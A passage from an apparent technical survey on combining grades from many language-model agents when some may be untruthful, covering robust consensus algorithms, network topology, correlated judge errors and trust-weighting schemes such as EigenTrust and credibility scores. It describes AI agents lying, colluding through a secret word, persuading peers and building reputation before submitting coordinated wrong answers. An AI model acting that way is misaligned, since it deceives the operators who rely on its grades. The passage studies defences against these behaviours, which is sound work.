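Ma and Olshevsky prove that, with exact agreements, the algorithm recovers the reliabilities of all honest graders if and only if the network of shared work is (2F + 1)-robust. Suppose one group of honest graders has values that are too high and another has values that are too low. Robustness means that some member of one of these groups has at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside it. At most F of them are liars, so at least F + 1 are honest. If the member's value is too high, the estimates from these honest neighbours are all lower. Trimming removes at most F of the low estimates, so at least one honest estimate remains and lowers the value. The same argument applies when the value is too low, and the two groups gradually converge.

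If a grader has only 2F neighbours outside its group, F of them could be liars that report the grader's current value. Trimming would then remove the other F, which are honest, and the two groups could keep their different values forever, like the two camps in the network of ten.

The condition is stricter than it first appears because the algorithm's network contains every grader twice. The algorithm keeps two values for each grader and updates each set of values from the other, so links run only between the two sets, and no grader is linked to its own copy. For F = 1, a group of seven graders who have all shared work with one another meets the condition, but a group of six does not.

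Ma and Olshevsky calculate that when tasks are assigned at random, their guarantee can cover about 16% of graders being adversaries, even with as many graders as there are people on Earth. In practice, the algorithm often tolerated more, including up to 28 adversaries in a simulation with 80 graders. Ma and Olshevsky also added adversaries to 17 sets of human judgements. The adversaries all gave the same answers, which were right only 10% of the time. The algorithm did better than every rival on 16 of the sets, and on five large ones it tolerated adversaries making up nearly half of the graders. It failed on the set where the ordinary workers were wrong 51% of the time.

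In the simulations, the algorithm handled consistent liars better than erratic ones. It made almost no errors when the adversaries were always wrong, because it gave them negative reliabilities and reversed their verdicts. Its error rate peaked at about 35% when they were right half the time.

### Judgement in place of links

SAC needs less robustness than Ma and Olshevsky's algorithm because it guarantees less. An agent that discards F neighbours needs 2F + 1 to be certain of keeping an honest one, since F could be liars and the F it discards could all be honest. SAC can work with F + 1 neighbours only if the agents' scores put the liars at the bottom, so its agents must be able to recognise a correct answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and remain stuck in its own error.

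Ma and Olshevsky's honest graders can be much weaker. A grader that is right 60% of the time is still useful if it shares enough tasks with others, but honest graders must make independent errors at a constant rate. If several share a bias, their agreements no longer follow the product rule, and they count among the algorithm's F corrupted graders. The algorithm also needs a long record, whereas SAC can work on a single question.

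SAC's assumption is reasonable for a small team of strong models answering questions they can check themselves. It is much less reasonable when the agents grade work they don't understand, and a long record of shared grades is then more useful.

### More links bring evidence and exposure

Adding links makes a network more robust and gives each agent more evidence, but it also gives liars more agents to persuade. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) express this trade-off as two limits in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. In their example, each of 32 agents takes a majority vote of its own opinion and its neighbours' opinions. If each opinion is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours for the vote to be right 90% of the time.

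The spread of errors sets the upper limit on the number of neighbours. If a misled agent has k neighbours and misleads each with an average effect of c, it misleads about ck of them. The error tends to spread if ck is greater than 1. With c at 0.04, an agent can have up to 24 neighbours, so any number from 16 to 24 satisfies both limits. With c at 0.08, it can have at most 12, which is fewer than the 16 needed for accuracy, so no network satisfies both limits.

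The upper limit applies only if each new link adds to the total exposure. If agents instead divide a fixed amount of communication among their neighbours, Niu and colleagues prove that the number of links no longer affects whether an error starts to spread.

In an experiment with six copies of Grok 4.3 on 36 tasks, an agent that started with a false claim directly misled an average of 0.67 others when it had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. This is a third of its neighbours in each case. The experiment did not measure the other side of the trade-off, which is how much the extra links improved accuracy.

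A link's effect also depends on which agents it connects. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) models each agent's belief as a mixture of its initial belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. If the other agents give their initial beliefs no lasting weight, a single agent that never changes its mind eventually converts every agent it can reach, however few links it has.

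If the honest agents hold on to their initial beliefs, the attacker's influence depends on its position. Suppose there are six agents, and each honest one gives equal weight to its initial belief and to the average belief of its neighbours. The attacker's share of the group's final average belief is 58% at the hub of a star network, 23% at a leaf of the star, and 31% in a fully connected network.

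Abedini and colleagues found the same order in experiments with six language models, using commonsense questions and questions about choosing software tools. They gave one of the six agents in each network a wrong answer and told it to defend that answer for ten rounds. They measured how often honest agents abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, on questions that all of them got right without an attacker.

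| Attacker's position | Attacker's neighbours | Honest neighbours per honest agent | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 5 | 0 | 65% |
| Fully connected network | 5 | 4 | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 1 | 1 for each leaf, 4 for the hub | 24% |

The attacker has five neighbours both at the hub and in the fully connected network, but it succeeds half as often in the fully connected network, where the honest agents can also hear one another. Links between honest agents therefore help protect them from an attacker they are linked to. An operator who doesn't know which agent is the attacker can at least avoid hubs. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) also identifies hubs as the most efficient targets, although some of its other results varied between models.

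Evidence on density from larger networks is mixed. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) compares five networks of 18 to 42 agents. With one persuader, 22–52% of agents moved towards its view in the densest network and 69–83% in the sparser ones. With two competing persuaders, the pattern reversed, with 49–68% moving towards the first persuader in the densest network and 37–55% in the others. Only one of the five networks was dense, so other features of that network may explain part of the difference.

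Making agents more stubborn also protects them, but Abedini and colleagues warn that it makes agreement harder and gives more influence to stubborn agents who are honestly mistaken. SAC's filter is more selective, since an agent can reject one neighbour and still learn from another. But the agent has to read a message before rejecting it, and a persuasive message may also earn a high score. The adversaries that Lee and colleagues used never argued for their answers, so SAC may do worse against attackers like the ones Abedini and colleagues used, which defended a wrong answer and rebutted their peers in every round.

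## Shared errors in a panel of nine language-model judges

Averaging and the product rule work best when graders make their mistakes independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far a panel of language models departs from independence. The nine judges came from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All are older than the leading models of late 2026.

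Each judge read the same 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli used their most common label as the right answer. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

All nine judges were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent and their error rates were the same, all nine would be right on only about 29 pairs and would almost never all be wrong. Kohli found a correlation φ of 0.391 between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs of judges, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the two judges always err on the same items.

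### The effective number of votes

A standard formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into a number of independent votes. Suppose k grades each have variance σ², and every pair of them has correlation φ. The variance of their sum is kσ² plus φσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by k² gives

variance of the average = σ² · [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k.

An average of n independent grades has variance σ²/n. The two variances are equal when n is

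effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Kohli's panel provides 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges would help very little. Five of the nine already provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and with the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

An operator who treats the nine grades as independent will therefore calculate a standard error about half the true one. In the earlier averaging example, the operator needed 160 independent grades to classify an agent, which nine independent graders could supply in 18 questions. With only 2.18 effective votes per question, the operator would need about 74 questions.

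Treating the judges as independent causes a larger error when the panel is unanimous. Suppose nine pass/fail graders are each right 70% of the time, and the answer they grade is equally likely to be right or wrong. If all nine pass it and their errors are independent, the odds that it is right are (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1 (99.95%). If the nine votes are worth only 2.18 independent ones, the odds are only about 6 to 1 (86%). The second estimate is rough, because the formula for the effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, not the odds after a unanimous vote. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

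The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error patterns, and their majority vote was right 94.0% of the time. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although finding the best judge requires an answer key.

Some of the correlation comes from ambiguous items. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. To measure the effect of ambiguity, Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each pair. Only ambiguity can correlate labels drawn this way, and the ten were worth 5.8 effective votes. Much of the correlation among the judges must therefore have another source.

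Pairs of judges from different developers had an average correlation of 0.39, only slightly lower than the 0.44 for pairs from the same developer. The most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini at 0.60, came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Other panels have given similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on three datasets of the same type. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations among 13 judges, and *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) sampled 16 votes per judge on which of two versions of a product would win in an experiment on real users (an A/B test).

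| Panel | Votes | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, four datasets | 9 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Li and colleagues, three datasets | 32 | 2.0–2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |
| *The Judge Knows When It Knows* | 16 | 1.9–2.6 |
| *RoPoLL*, three datasets | unlimited (projected from 13) | 1.4–2.0 |

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than each of its members. The number of effective votes also depends on what the operator wants to measure. Li and colleagues found that their 32 judges matched the overall spread of human labels about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. By a measure of how varied the judges' errors were, the panel was equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people.

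They also found that an operator can improve a small panel by making it more varied. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, they swapped at most two members. This raised the measure of variety by 25% to 56% and the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, but their errors overlapped with those of other members. The replacements ranked 15th or lower. Choosing the swaps required knowing the right answers, so an operator without an answer key could not copy the procedure directly.

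### Why shared errors look like agreement on the truth

An operator who knows the error correlation can correct for lost precision by asking more questions. The harder problem is that grades alone do not reveal the correlation. When errors are dependent, the product rule for two graders' agreement gains a second term:

agreement(i, j) = s(i) · s(j) + φ(i, j) · √[(1 − s(i)²)(1 − s(j)²)].

The operator sees only the total. Suppose that, among three graders, each pair gives the same verdict on 82% of outputs, which is an agreement of 0.64. At least three explanations fit these figures.

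| Account | Each grader is right | Error correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good graders with independent errors | 90% | 0 | 0.64 |
| Weaker graders who share errors | 70% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Graders who make the same guesses | 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

If half of the outputs are right and graders err equally often on right and wrong ones, all three accounts can produce the same distribution of grades, so asking more questions would not distinguish them.

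The product rule always chooses the first account. If pass/fail graders had the same error correlation as Kohli's judges and the same accuracy, 67.5% on average, the rule would give an estimated accuracy of about 84%. The Dawid-Skene model, which also assumes independent errors, scored 70.7% on Kohli's main dataset, slightly worse than a plain majority vote.

In the A/B tests in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, judges that used different models or prompts agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than they agreed with the real outcomes. An operator without the outcomes would have seen only the strong agreement and could have mistaken it for accuracy. These judges were trying to predict correctly, but liars who coordinated their grades could create the same impression.

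### Bounds that do not require independence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what an operator can infer without assuming anything about how graders' errors are related. With no information beyond the grades, the share θ of an agent's answers that are right could be anything from 0 to 1, because any pattern of grades could come from graders whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Right and wrong answers would then receive the same mix of grades, whatever the value of θ.

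It doesn't help to assume that right answers receive at least as many passes as wrong ones. Graders who ignore the truth pass both equally often, so they also meet this condition.

Checked examples do help. Suppose they show that a grader passes at least a share a of right answers and fails at least a share b of wrong ones. If the grader passes a share m of the agent's answers overall, two limits follow:

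- The right answers alone produce at least aθ passes, so m is at least aθ.
- The grader passes at most all of the right answers and a share 1 − b of the wrong ones, so m is at most θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ).

Rearranging these gives

(m + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ m/a.

Chen and colleagues applied the bounds to 1,000 responses that three older models had checked for toxic content. Experts had found that 65.0% were toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses, including 79.5% of the toxic ones, and cleared 87.1% of the non-toxic ones. The lower bound on the toxic share is therefore (0.562 + 0.871 − 1)/0.871, or 49.7%, and the upper bound is 0.562/0.795, or 70.7%. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 were less accurate, and their reports did not narrow the range.

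| What the operator knows | Possible share of toxic responses |
|---|---|
| All reports, but nothing about accuracy | 0–100% |
| Each model's reports and measured accuracy | 49.7–70.7% |
| The same, allowing for error in the measured accuracy | 46.8–74.4% |
| Only the number of flags per response, and the models' average accuracy | 34.8–73.1% |

The last row shows the information lost by storing vote counts instead of a full grade matrix. In 25.0% of cases, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo flagged the response, and in 1.0%, only GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 did. A vote count records both patterns as two flags, although GPT-4 was much more accurate than Claude-2.

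The range is wide partly because the formula uses the measured accuracies only as minimums. If GPT-4's two rates were exact, its flags alone would give a share of (0.562 + 0.871 − 1)/(0.795 + 0.871 − 1), or 65.0%. But an operator can rarely be sure that rates measured on one set of answers apply exactly to another, especially if an untruthful agent writes its answers to fool the grader.

### Modelling the dependence

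The main alternative to accepting a range is to model how graders' errors are related. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that this can make a large difference. In its simplest example, each judge passes half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so no judge is useful alone. But the judges tend to agree on right answers, with most passing the answer or most failing it, while they split about evenly on wrong ones.

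A method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, however many judges there are, but one that uses how one-sided the vote is makes almost no errors when there are many judges. In a second version of the example, every judge is better than chance, but the method that assumes independence still gets a fixed share of answers wrong because the judges sometimes nearly all agree on the wrong verdict.

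These theorems assume that the better method uses the correct model of the dependence. In practice, the operator has to estimate that model from the grades, but by Chen and colleagues' result, this is impossible without a further assumption. *CARE* (2026) assumes that hidden factors such as an answer's length or style influence several judges at once, and tries to separate these factors from quality.

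Another option is to assume that agents with the same base model make the same errors. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) does this in BP-TD, a belief-propagation method for multiple-choice questions. Much like the expectation-maximisation procedure for the jury of nine small models, BP-TD alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each agent's reliability. But when n agents share a base model, it gives each agent's vote a weight of 1/n, so the group has about one vote in total.

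The pool had 13 small agents running on five base models. Six used Llama 3.2 and four used Qwen2.5, with different prompts or ways of sampling answers, and the other three each had its own base model. Suppose the Llama agents all choose B, the Qwen agents and one other choose A, and the remaining two choose C and D. A simple vote selects B by six to five. With the weights, A has two votes and B has one.

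This pool suited the method well because the Llama agents were the weakest. On 160 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they answered 43–49% correctly, compared with 76–83% for the Qwen agents.

| Method | 160 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 67.4% |
| BP-TD with equal weights | 51.3% | 63.3% |
| BP-TD, grouped by base model | 71.6% | 70.7% |
| BP-TD, grouped by how often agents agree | 71.6% | 70.2% |
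| Best single agent, chosen using known answers | 82.3% | 78.7% |

With equal weights, BP-TD is nearly the same as a simple Dawid-Skene model, and it did worse than a majority vote. It treated the Llama agents' agreement as a sign of reliability and gave them even more influence. A standard Dawid-Skene model chose the Llama agents' most common answer on 98.8% of the 160 questions. Its reliability estimates had a rank correlation of −0.62 with the agents' true accuracy, so it tended to rank less accurate agents higher. The problem did not occur with simulated agents whose errors were independent, which suggests that dependence between the agents' errors caused it.

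BP-TD's reliability estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with true accuracy on the 160 questions and 0.68 on the 10,000. For someone looking for unreliable agents, this matters more than the improvement in answers. Nearly all of that improvement came from the weights, since a single weighted vote scored 71.7% on the smaller set.

On the three other benchmarks, BP-TD was not significantly better than a majority vote. On TruthfulQA, it scored 58.6% when it grouped agents by base model, against 65.0% for the majority vote, though this difference was not significant either.

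### When a group deserves its votes

Giving a group one vote helps mainly when the group is less accurate than other agents. Berti-Equille tested many smaller pools drawn from the same 13 agents. On MMLU, BP-TD beat the majority vote in 98% of randomly chosen pools whose largest group was not the most accurate, with a median gain of about 10 percentage points. It did worse than the majority vote in 84% of the pools whose largest group was the most accurate, with a median loss of about 3 points. Adding ten imperfect copies of the best agent to the full pool raised the majority vote's accuracy from 61% to 81%, while BP-TD stayed at 71–72%.

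The operator may also not know which agents share a base model, because a developer may not disclose it and an untruthful agent could lie about it. In another test, Berti-Equille added simulated agents that all gave the same wrong answers to a set of school science questions. When the method's input showed that these agents shared a base model, its accuracy stayed at about 86% however many were added. When they appeared to have different base models, grouping agents by how often they agreed still gave about 72% accuracy, while the majority vote's accuracy fell sharply once the simulated agents were in the majority.

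A more direct approach, grouping agents that make the same mistakes, scored only about 46%. The method needs an estimate of the right answer to recognise a mistake, but the false agents had already determined that estimate, so they appeared to make no mistakes.

Grouping agents by agreement avoids this circularity, but it also reduces the weights of truthful agents who know the right answers, because they agree with one another too. The loss was small with simulated agents that really were independent, where BP-TD scored 98.3% and the Dawid-Skene model scored 99.2%. The result also depends on how much agreement the method requires to form a group. On MMLU, BP-TD did worse than a majority vote when the threshold was so high that only nearly identical agents formed groups.

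Kohli's panel was worth about two independent votes, but grouping its judges by developer would leave seven. Knowing the base models would therefore not have been enough to account for the judges' shared errors.

Berti-Equille tested two statistics for predicting, from the answers alone, whether the weights would help. Neither did much better than chance across the four benchmarks. A few checked answers were far more useful. With 20 of them on MMLU, picking the agent that got the most right gave an accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 71.1% for BP-TD. On three of the four benchmarks, picking an agent this way beat every method of combining answers. However, all the agents were small, and larger models may share fewer errors.

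### Graders who see one another's views

Kohli's judges never saw one another's verdicts, so their shared errors came from what they already had in common, such as similar training data. Agents in a network may also read one another's views before grading, which can be another reason their errors are dependent.

Guerra and colleagues tested whether other people's views change how a judge rates an answer. A language model answered a question, read short statements from six invented, named people, and then answered again. The six people all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were evenly split. Judges then rated the revised answer twice from 1 to 5, once without seeing the statements and once with them. Because the answer was identical both times, any systematic change in its rating had to come from the judge.

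The table shows how the statements changed the odds of a rating above any given level on TruthfulQA, according to the researchers' statistical model. A value of 1 means no change. The values for the two GPT judges were estimated separately, so they are not exactly comparable with the others.

| Judge | When all six people were right | When all six were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | × 1.89 | × 0.53 |
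| Qwen2.5-7B | × 0.99 | × 1.01 |
| GPT-4o | × 0.91 | × 1.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | × 0.84 | × 1.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | × 0.79 | × 1.27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | × 0.72 | × 1.39 |

Mistral gave higher ratings when the six people were right, while four of the other judges gave lower ones. It is not clear why. The model did not account for whether the answer under review agreed with the six people, so the figures do not show whether a judge was following them. Qwen's ratings hardly changed on TruthfulQA but moved in the same direction as Mistral's on the two other benchmarks.

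For an operator, the shared direction of the effects matters as much as their size. If several graders read the same discussion and all become more lenient, averaging their grades will not remove the added leniency. A mixed panel may cancel some of it, but only by chance.

The statements also affected the answers. On TruthfulQA, the researchers used a separate language model to estimate how strongly each revised answer supported a particular false claim. Support averaged 14.2% when the answering model saw no statements, 9.0% when all six people were right and 32.6% when all six were wrong. With wrong statements, support rose from 25.5% to 39.7% when one of the six people had a title such as "team leader". A false claim that circulates before grading can therefore make agents give the same wrong answer and change how their peers grade it.

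The experiment used scripted opinions about the question, and real agents might react differently to one another's grades. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines the closer case of a judge that can see an earlier score and may stay too close to it, as people often do. A judge can see the earlier score by accident, for example when a system attaches it to a revised answer.

The simplest precaution is to collect every grade before agents can see one another's views. If agents have to communicate, the operator can compare their answers with those they give in isolation. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to estimate how much of the dependence between agents comes from communication, and adjusts the confidence in the group's answer accordingly. The paper found that the same level of agreement could be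 reliable in one network and a false consensus in another. On five benchmarks, the adjusted confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

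## Weighting graders by the trust they have earned

A grader's weight can also depend on the grades it receives from others. This makes sense if agents that answer well also grade well. The definition is circular, since each agent's weight depends on the weights of the agents that grade it, but repeating a simple calculation produces consistent weights.

### EigenTrust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) described this calculation as a way to protect file-sharing networks, where people download files from strangers' computers and some of the files are fake. Each computer scores every other computer by subtracting the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones, and replaces negative scores with zero. It then divides each score by the sum of all the scores it gave, so that the trust it gives out adds up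 to 100%.

Because every agent has the same total to give, a liar cannot gain influence by grading more extremely than others. But the division discards information. A share of zero can mean a bad record or no contact, and equal shares can mean that an agent finds everyone excellent or everyone mediocre.

Let c(i, j) be the share of its trust that agent i gives to agent j, and let t(i) be agent i's current weight. All agents start with equal weights, and each step replaces them with

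new t(j) = t(1) · c(1, j) + t(2) · c(2, j) + … + t(n) · c(n, j).

The operator repeats this step until the weights stop changing. The result is called a stationary vector. In a simulation with 1,000 computers, reaching it took fewer than ten steps.

Suppose A and B are truthful and C and D are not. A and B each give 90% of their trust to the other and 5% to each of C and D. C and D each give half of their trust to the other and a quarter to each of A and B. The combined weight of A and B starts at 50%, rises to 70% after one step and 78% after two, and settles at 83.3%. The first step gives all four agents' opinions equal weight when averaging their trust shares. Later steps raise the truthful pair's weight further because C's and D's opinions count for less.

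### Liars that trust only each other

Now suppose C and D give all their trust to each other. At each step, A and B pass 10% of their weight to C and D and get nothing back. Their combined weight falls to 45% after one step and 17% after ten, and keeps shrinking toward zero. A plain average would have put C and D only slightly ahead, with 27.5% each against 22.5% each for A and B.

An honest majority does not protect a trust-weighted average, although it does protect a plain average if liars do not grade too extremely. Two liars could do the same to a hundred truthful agents, as long as the truthful agents give them a little trust.

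Kamvar and colleagues solve this with anchors, which they call pre-trusted peers. Each step returns a fixed share of all the weight to these agents. If A and B are the anchors and the share is 10%, their combined weight x must satisfy

x = 0.9 × 0.9x + 0.1,

which gives 52.6%. The liars keep the other 47.4%.

The operator has to know in advance that A and B are truthful, so the method finds no new truthful agents in this example. The table shows the final weights when A is the only anchor and the method has to find B.

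| Share returned to A | A | B | C and D, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 29.1% | 23.6% | 23.7% |
| 20% | 41.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 28.2% | 4.5% |

At 10%, B still ranks just below both liars. A larger share fixes this, but the result then depends mostly on A's opinions. If A gave good grades to the wrong agents, few other grades would count enough to correct the mistake.

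In the simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, 3 of the 63 honest computers were anchors. When 40% of all computers belonged to a group of liars that vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake without the trust scores and about 10% with them. Roughly half of that 10% came from honest users who shared bad files by mistake. Without anchors, the liars greatly increased their scores by vouching for one another.

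The liars did better when some of them shared only good files and gave the trust they earned to others that shared only fakes. This group needed about 400 good uploads to spread 5,000 fake files, while liars that each mixed good and fake files needed more than 1,000. EigenTrust assumes that agents which provide good files also report honestly on others, and the liars that shared only good files broke that assumption. A language-model agent that answers truthfully but grades falsely would break it too.

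### EigenBench

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applies EigenTrust to language models. It measures how well models' behaviour matches a written set of values, such as kindness or conservatism. It does not test truthfulness, but it shows how to turn models' evaluations of one another into a trust matrix.

The method starts with comparisons in which two models respond to the same scenario and a third model judges the responses. The judge writes a short reflection on each response, then chooses the one that fits the values better or declares a tie. The responding models never see the values, and the judge doesn't know which models wrote the responses. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and if it prefers a different response each time, the comparison counts as a tie.

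The researchers then fit a statistical model to the comparisons. Each judge i gets a list of numbers u(i), called its lens, which describes what it pays attention to. Each responding model j gets a list v(j), called its disposition, which describes how it behaves. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives u(i) · v(j), and judge i's opinion of model j is

s(i, j) = exp(u(i) · v(j)).

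Leaving ties aside, the odds that judge i prefers model j to model k are s(i, j) to s(i, k). Each judge also has a number for how readily it declares ties. The fitting procedure finds the numbers that make the observed comparisons most likely.

The trust that judge i gives to model j is the estimated probability that i would pick j's response as the best of all. If a judge's values of s for three models are 3, 2 and 1 and it never declares ties, it gives them 50%, 33% and 17% of its trust. Repeated multiplication then produces the final weights. Chang and colleagues compare this to a rotating job, where each judge hands over to the model whose answer it rates best, and a model's final weight is the share of time it would spend as judge.

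Finally, they convert each weight t to a score of 1500 + 400 · log₁₀(Nt), where N is the number of models. An average weight gives a score of 1500, and twice that weight gives about 1620.

The main test used eight models from 2025 and about 30,000 comparisons on 1,000 questions from an online forum. For kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with a score of 1551 and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 1435, so Gemini had almost twice Llama's weight. The models' ratings of their own kindness were quite different from this ranking. Grok 4 gave itself full marks and came sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating of the eight and came third.

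Seven people, including some of the researchers, also compared responses. The models' judgements differed from the people's about as much as the people's differed from one another. In another test, five models each took on five personas, such as "empathetic" or "corporate". The persona explained 79% of the variation in weights and the underlying model 21%, so the scores mostly reflected how the researchers had told the models to behave.

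The result most relevant to truthfulness comes from GPQA, the set of hard science questions. Fifteen models answered 448 questions and judged one another's answers without the answer key. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. However, none of the models was trying to deceive. The final weights also ranged only from 4.8% to 7.6%, so the judges counted almost equally, and a plain average of the trust matrix would probably have given a similar ranking.

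Chang and colleagues also tested collusion by adding up to five copies of a persona that put a secret word in its answers and favoured any answer containing it. The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew, though they did not always follow the instruction to favour one another. The researchers expect that with a more forceful prompt, colluders would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority. The example with C and D suggests that colluders might not need a majority if they gave outsiders almost no trust.

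EigenBench can also use anchors. In one version, each step reassigns some of the weight according to human judges' opinions. For six models and two people, the scores without human input generally lay between the two people's own scores.

### Credibility scores

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) bases each agent's weight on the results of past tasks instead of its peers' opinions. Every agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5. A team answers a question, and a coordinating model combines the agents' answers, giving more weight to agents with higher scores. The team then receives a reward from −1 for a bad answer to 1 for a good one.

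The system has to work out how much each agent contributed to the answer. If the agents do not communicate, it uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. For every possible group of the other agents, this compares the reward for the combined answer with and without the agent, then takes a weighted average of the differences. A team of five has 32 possible combinations of agents to evaluate. If the agents talk to one another, removing one could change what the others say, so an outside language model reads the discussion and estimates each agent's contribution instead.

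The published update rule is

new score = old score × (1 + η · contribution · reward),

where η sets the speed of learning. Under this rule, a wrong team answer would lower the score of every agent that contributed to it. But in the paper's worked examples, agents that contributed less than an equal share gained when the team was wrong. The figures there fit a rule that first subtracts the equal share, 1/N for N agents, from each contribution, with η at about 0.1.

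With this corrected rule, a majority of liars can lose control quickly. Suppose three liars and two truthful agents start with equal scores, the team keeps answering wrongly, and the outside model splits all the blame equally among the three liars. Each wrong answer then lowers each liar's score by 1.3% and raises each truthful agent's score by 2%. After 13 wrong answers, the two truthful agents together outweigh the three liars.

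The experiments also used teams of two truthful agents and three adversaries instructed to introduce subtle errors. All the agents were small open models, and GPT-4o mini was the outside judge. The table shows the coordinator's accuracy without and with the credibility scores when the agents communicated over six random links.

| Agents | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Multiple-choice mathematics and statistics | Harder mathematics (MATH) |
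|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 39.5% → 47.5% | 20.5% → 35.5% | 33% → 40% |
| Mistral, 7B | 6% → 12% | 12% → 21% | 6% → 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 65% → 75.5% | 17.5% → 43% | 56% → 65% |

In another test on the multiple-choice questions, accuracy stayed at about 31% as the number of adversaries among the five agents varied from one to four. Without the scores, it never rose above 24%. But these questions have four options, so random guessing would give 25%.

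A majority vote did better than the credibility scores on the school mathematics problems, even though most of the agents were adversaries. The adversaries occasionally switched to the right answer during the discussion, so they were somewhat weaker opponents than the same number of consistent adversaries would have been. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to deceive might be harder to detect.

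### The outside signal

The system can cope with a majority of liars because the reward comes from an answer key or an outside judge that the operator trusts, not from the agents. In the mirror example, swapping the truthful and untruthful agents leaves every grade unchanged, but it would change which answers match the key. The system needs a new reward from the key or judge for every question it learns from.

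If the reward comes from another fallible model, the method depends on that model's accuracy instead of on an honest majority. In the example with three liars, if this judge gives the opposite reward on a random 30% of questions, the truthful agents need about 31 questions on average to gain control, instead of 13. At 50%, the scores don't tend to move in either direction, and above 50% the liars gain.

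In the experiments, replacing the judge, GPT-4o mini, with the much smaller Llama 3.2 reduced the Qwen agents' accuracy on school mathematics by 54%. The smaller judge often assigned contributions wrongly, and sometimes returned only two numbers for a team of five.

On a programming benchmark, GPT-4o mini itself often gave full reward to programs that did not work, even though it saw a reference solution and a set of tests. On 50 problems, the system with credibility scores solved 12–16%, while a single agent solved 32% before any discussion. Running the tests would have given a more reliable reward than asking a model to read them. Where no tests exist, a stronger judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues note that it might then be simpler to have the judge do the task.

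### Agents that earn trust and then abuse it

Past results are also a poor guide if an agent changes its behaviour. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of ten in which three malicious agents behave well until they have a high reputation, then all submit the same wrong answer. The three can outvote the other seven if each has more than 2.33 times the weight of an honest agent.

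MiniRep therefore checks each new answer before counting it. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, a second detector looks for signs of manipulation, and a cap limits the total weight of agents that share a base model. On competition mathematics, MiniRep averaged 61.95% under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best of seven alternatives, which included EigenTrust. Without an attack, it led by 66.75% to 59.25%. Attacks lowered MiniRep's average by about 4.8 points and the best alternative result by about 4.9, so most of MiniRep's advantage seems to come from judging answers better rather than from greater resistance to liars.

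Zhang and colleagues also argue that older reputation systems suit debates poorly. A person who downloads a fake file knows who supplied it, but a debate produces a single combined answer, so the person reading it can't tell which agent was at fault.

### How many checked answers are needed

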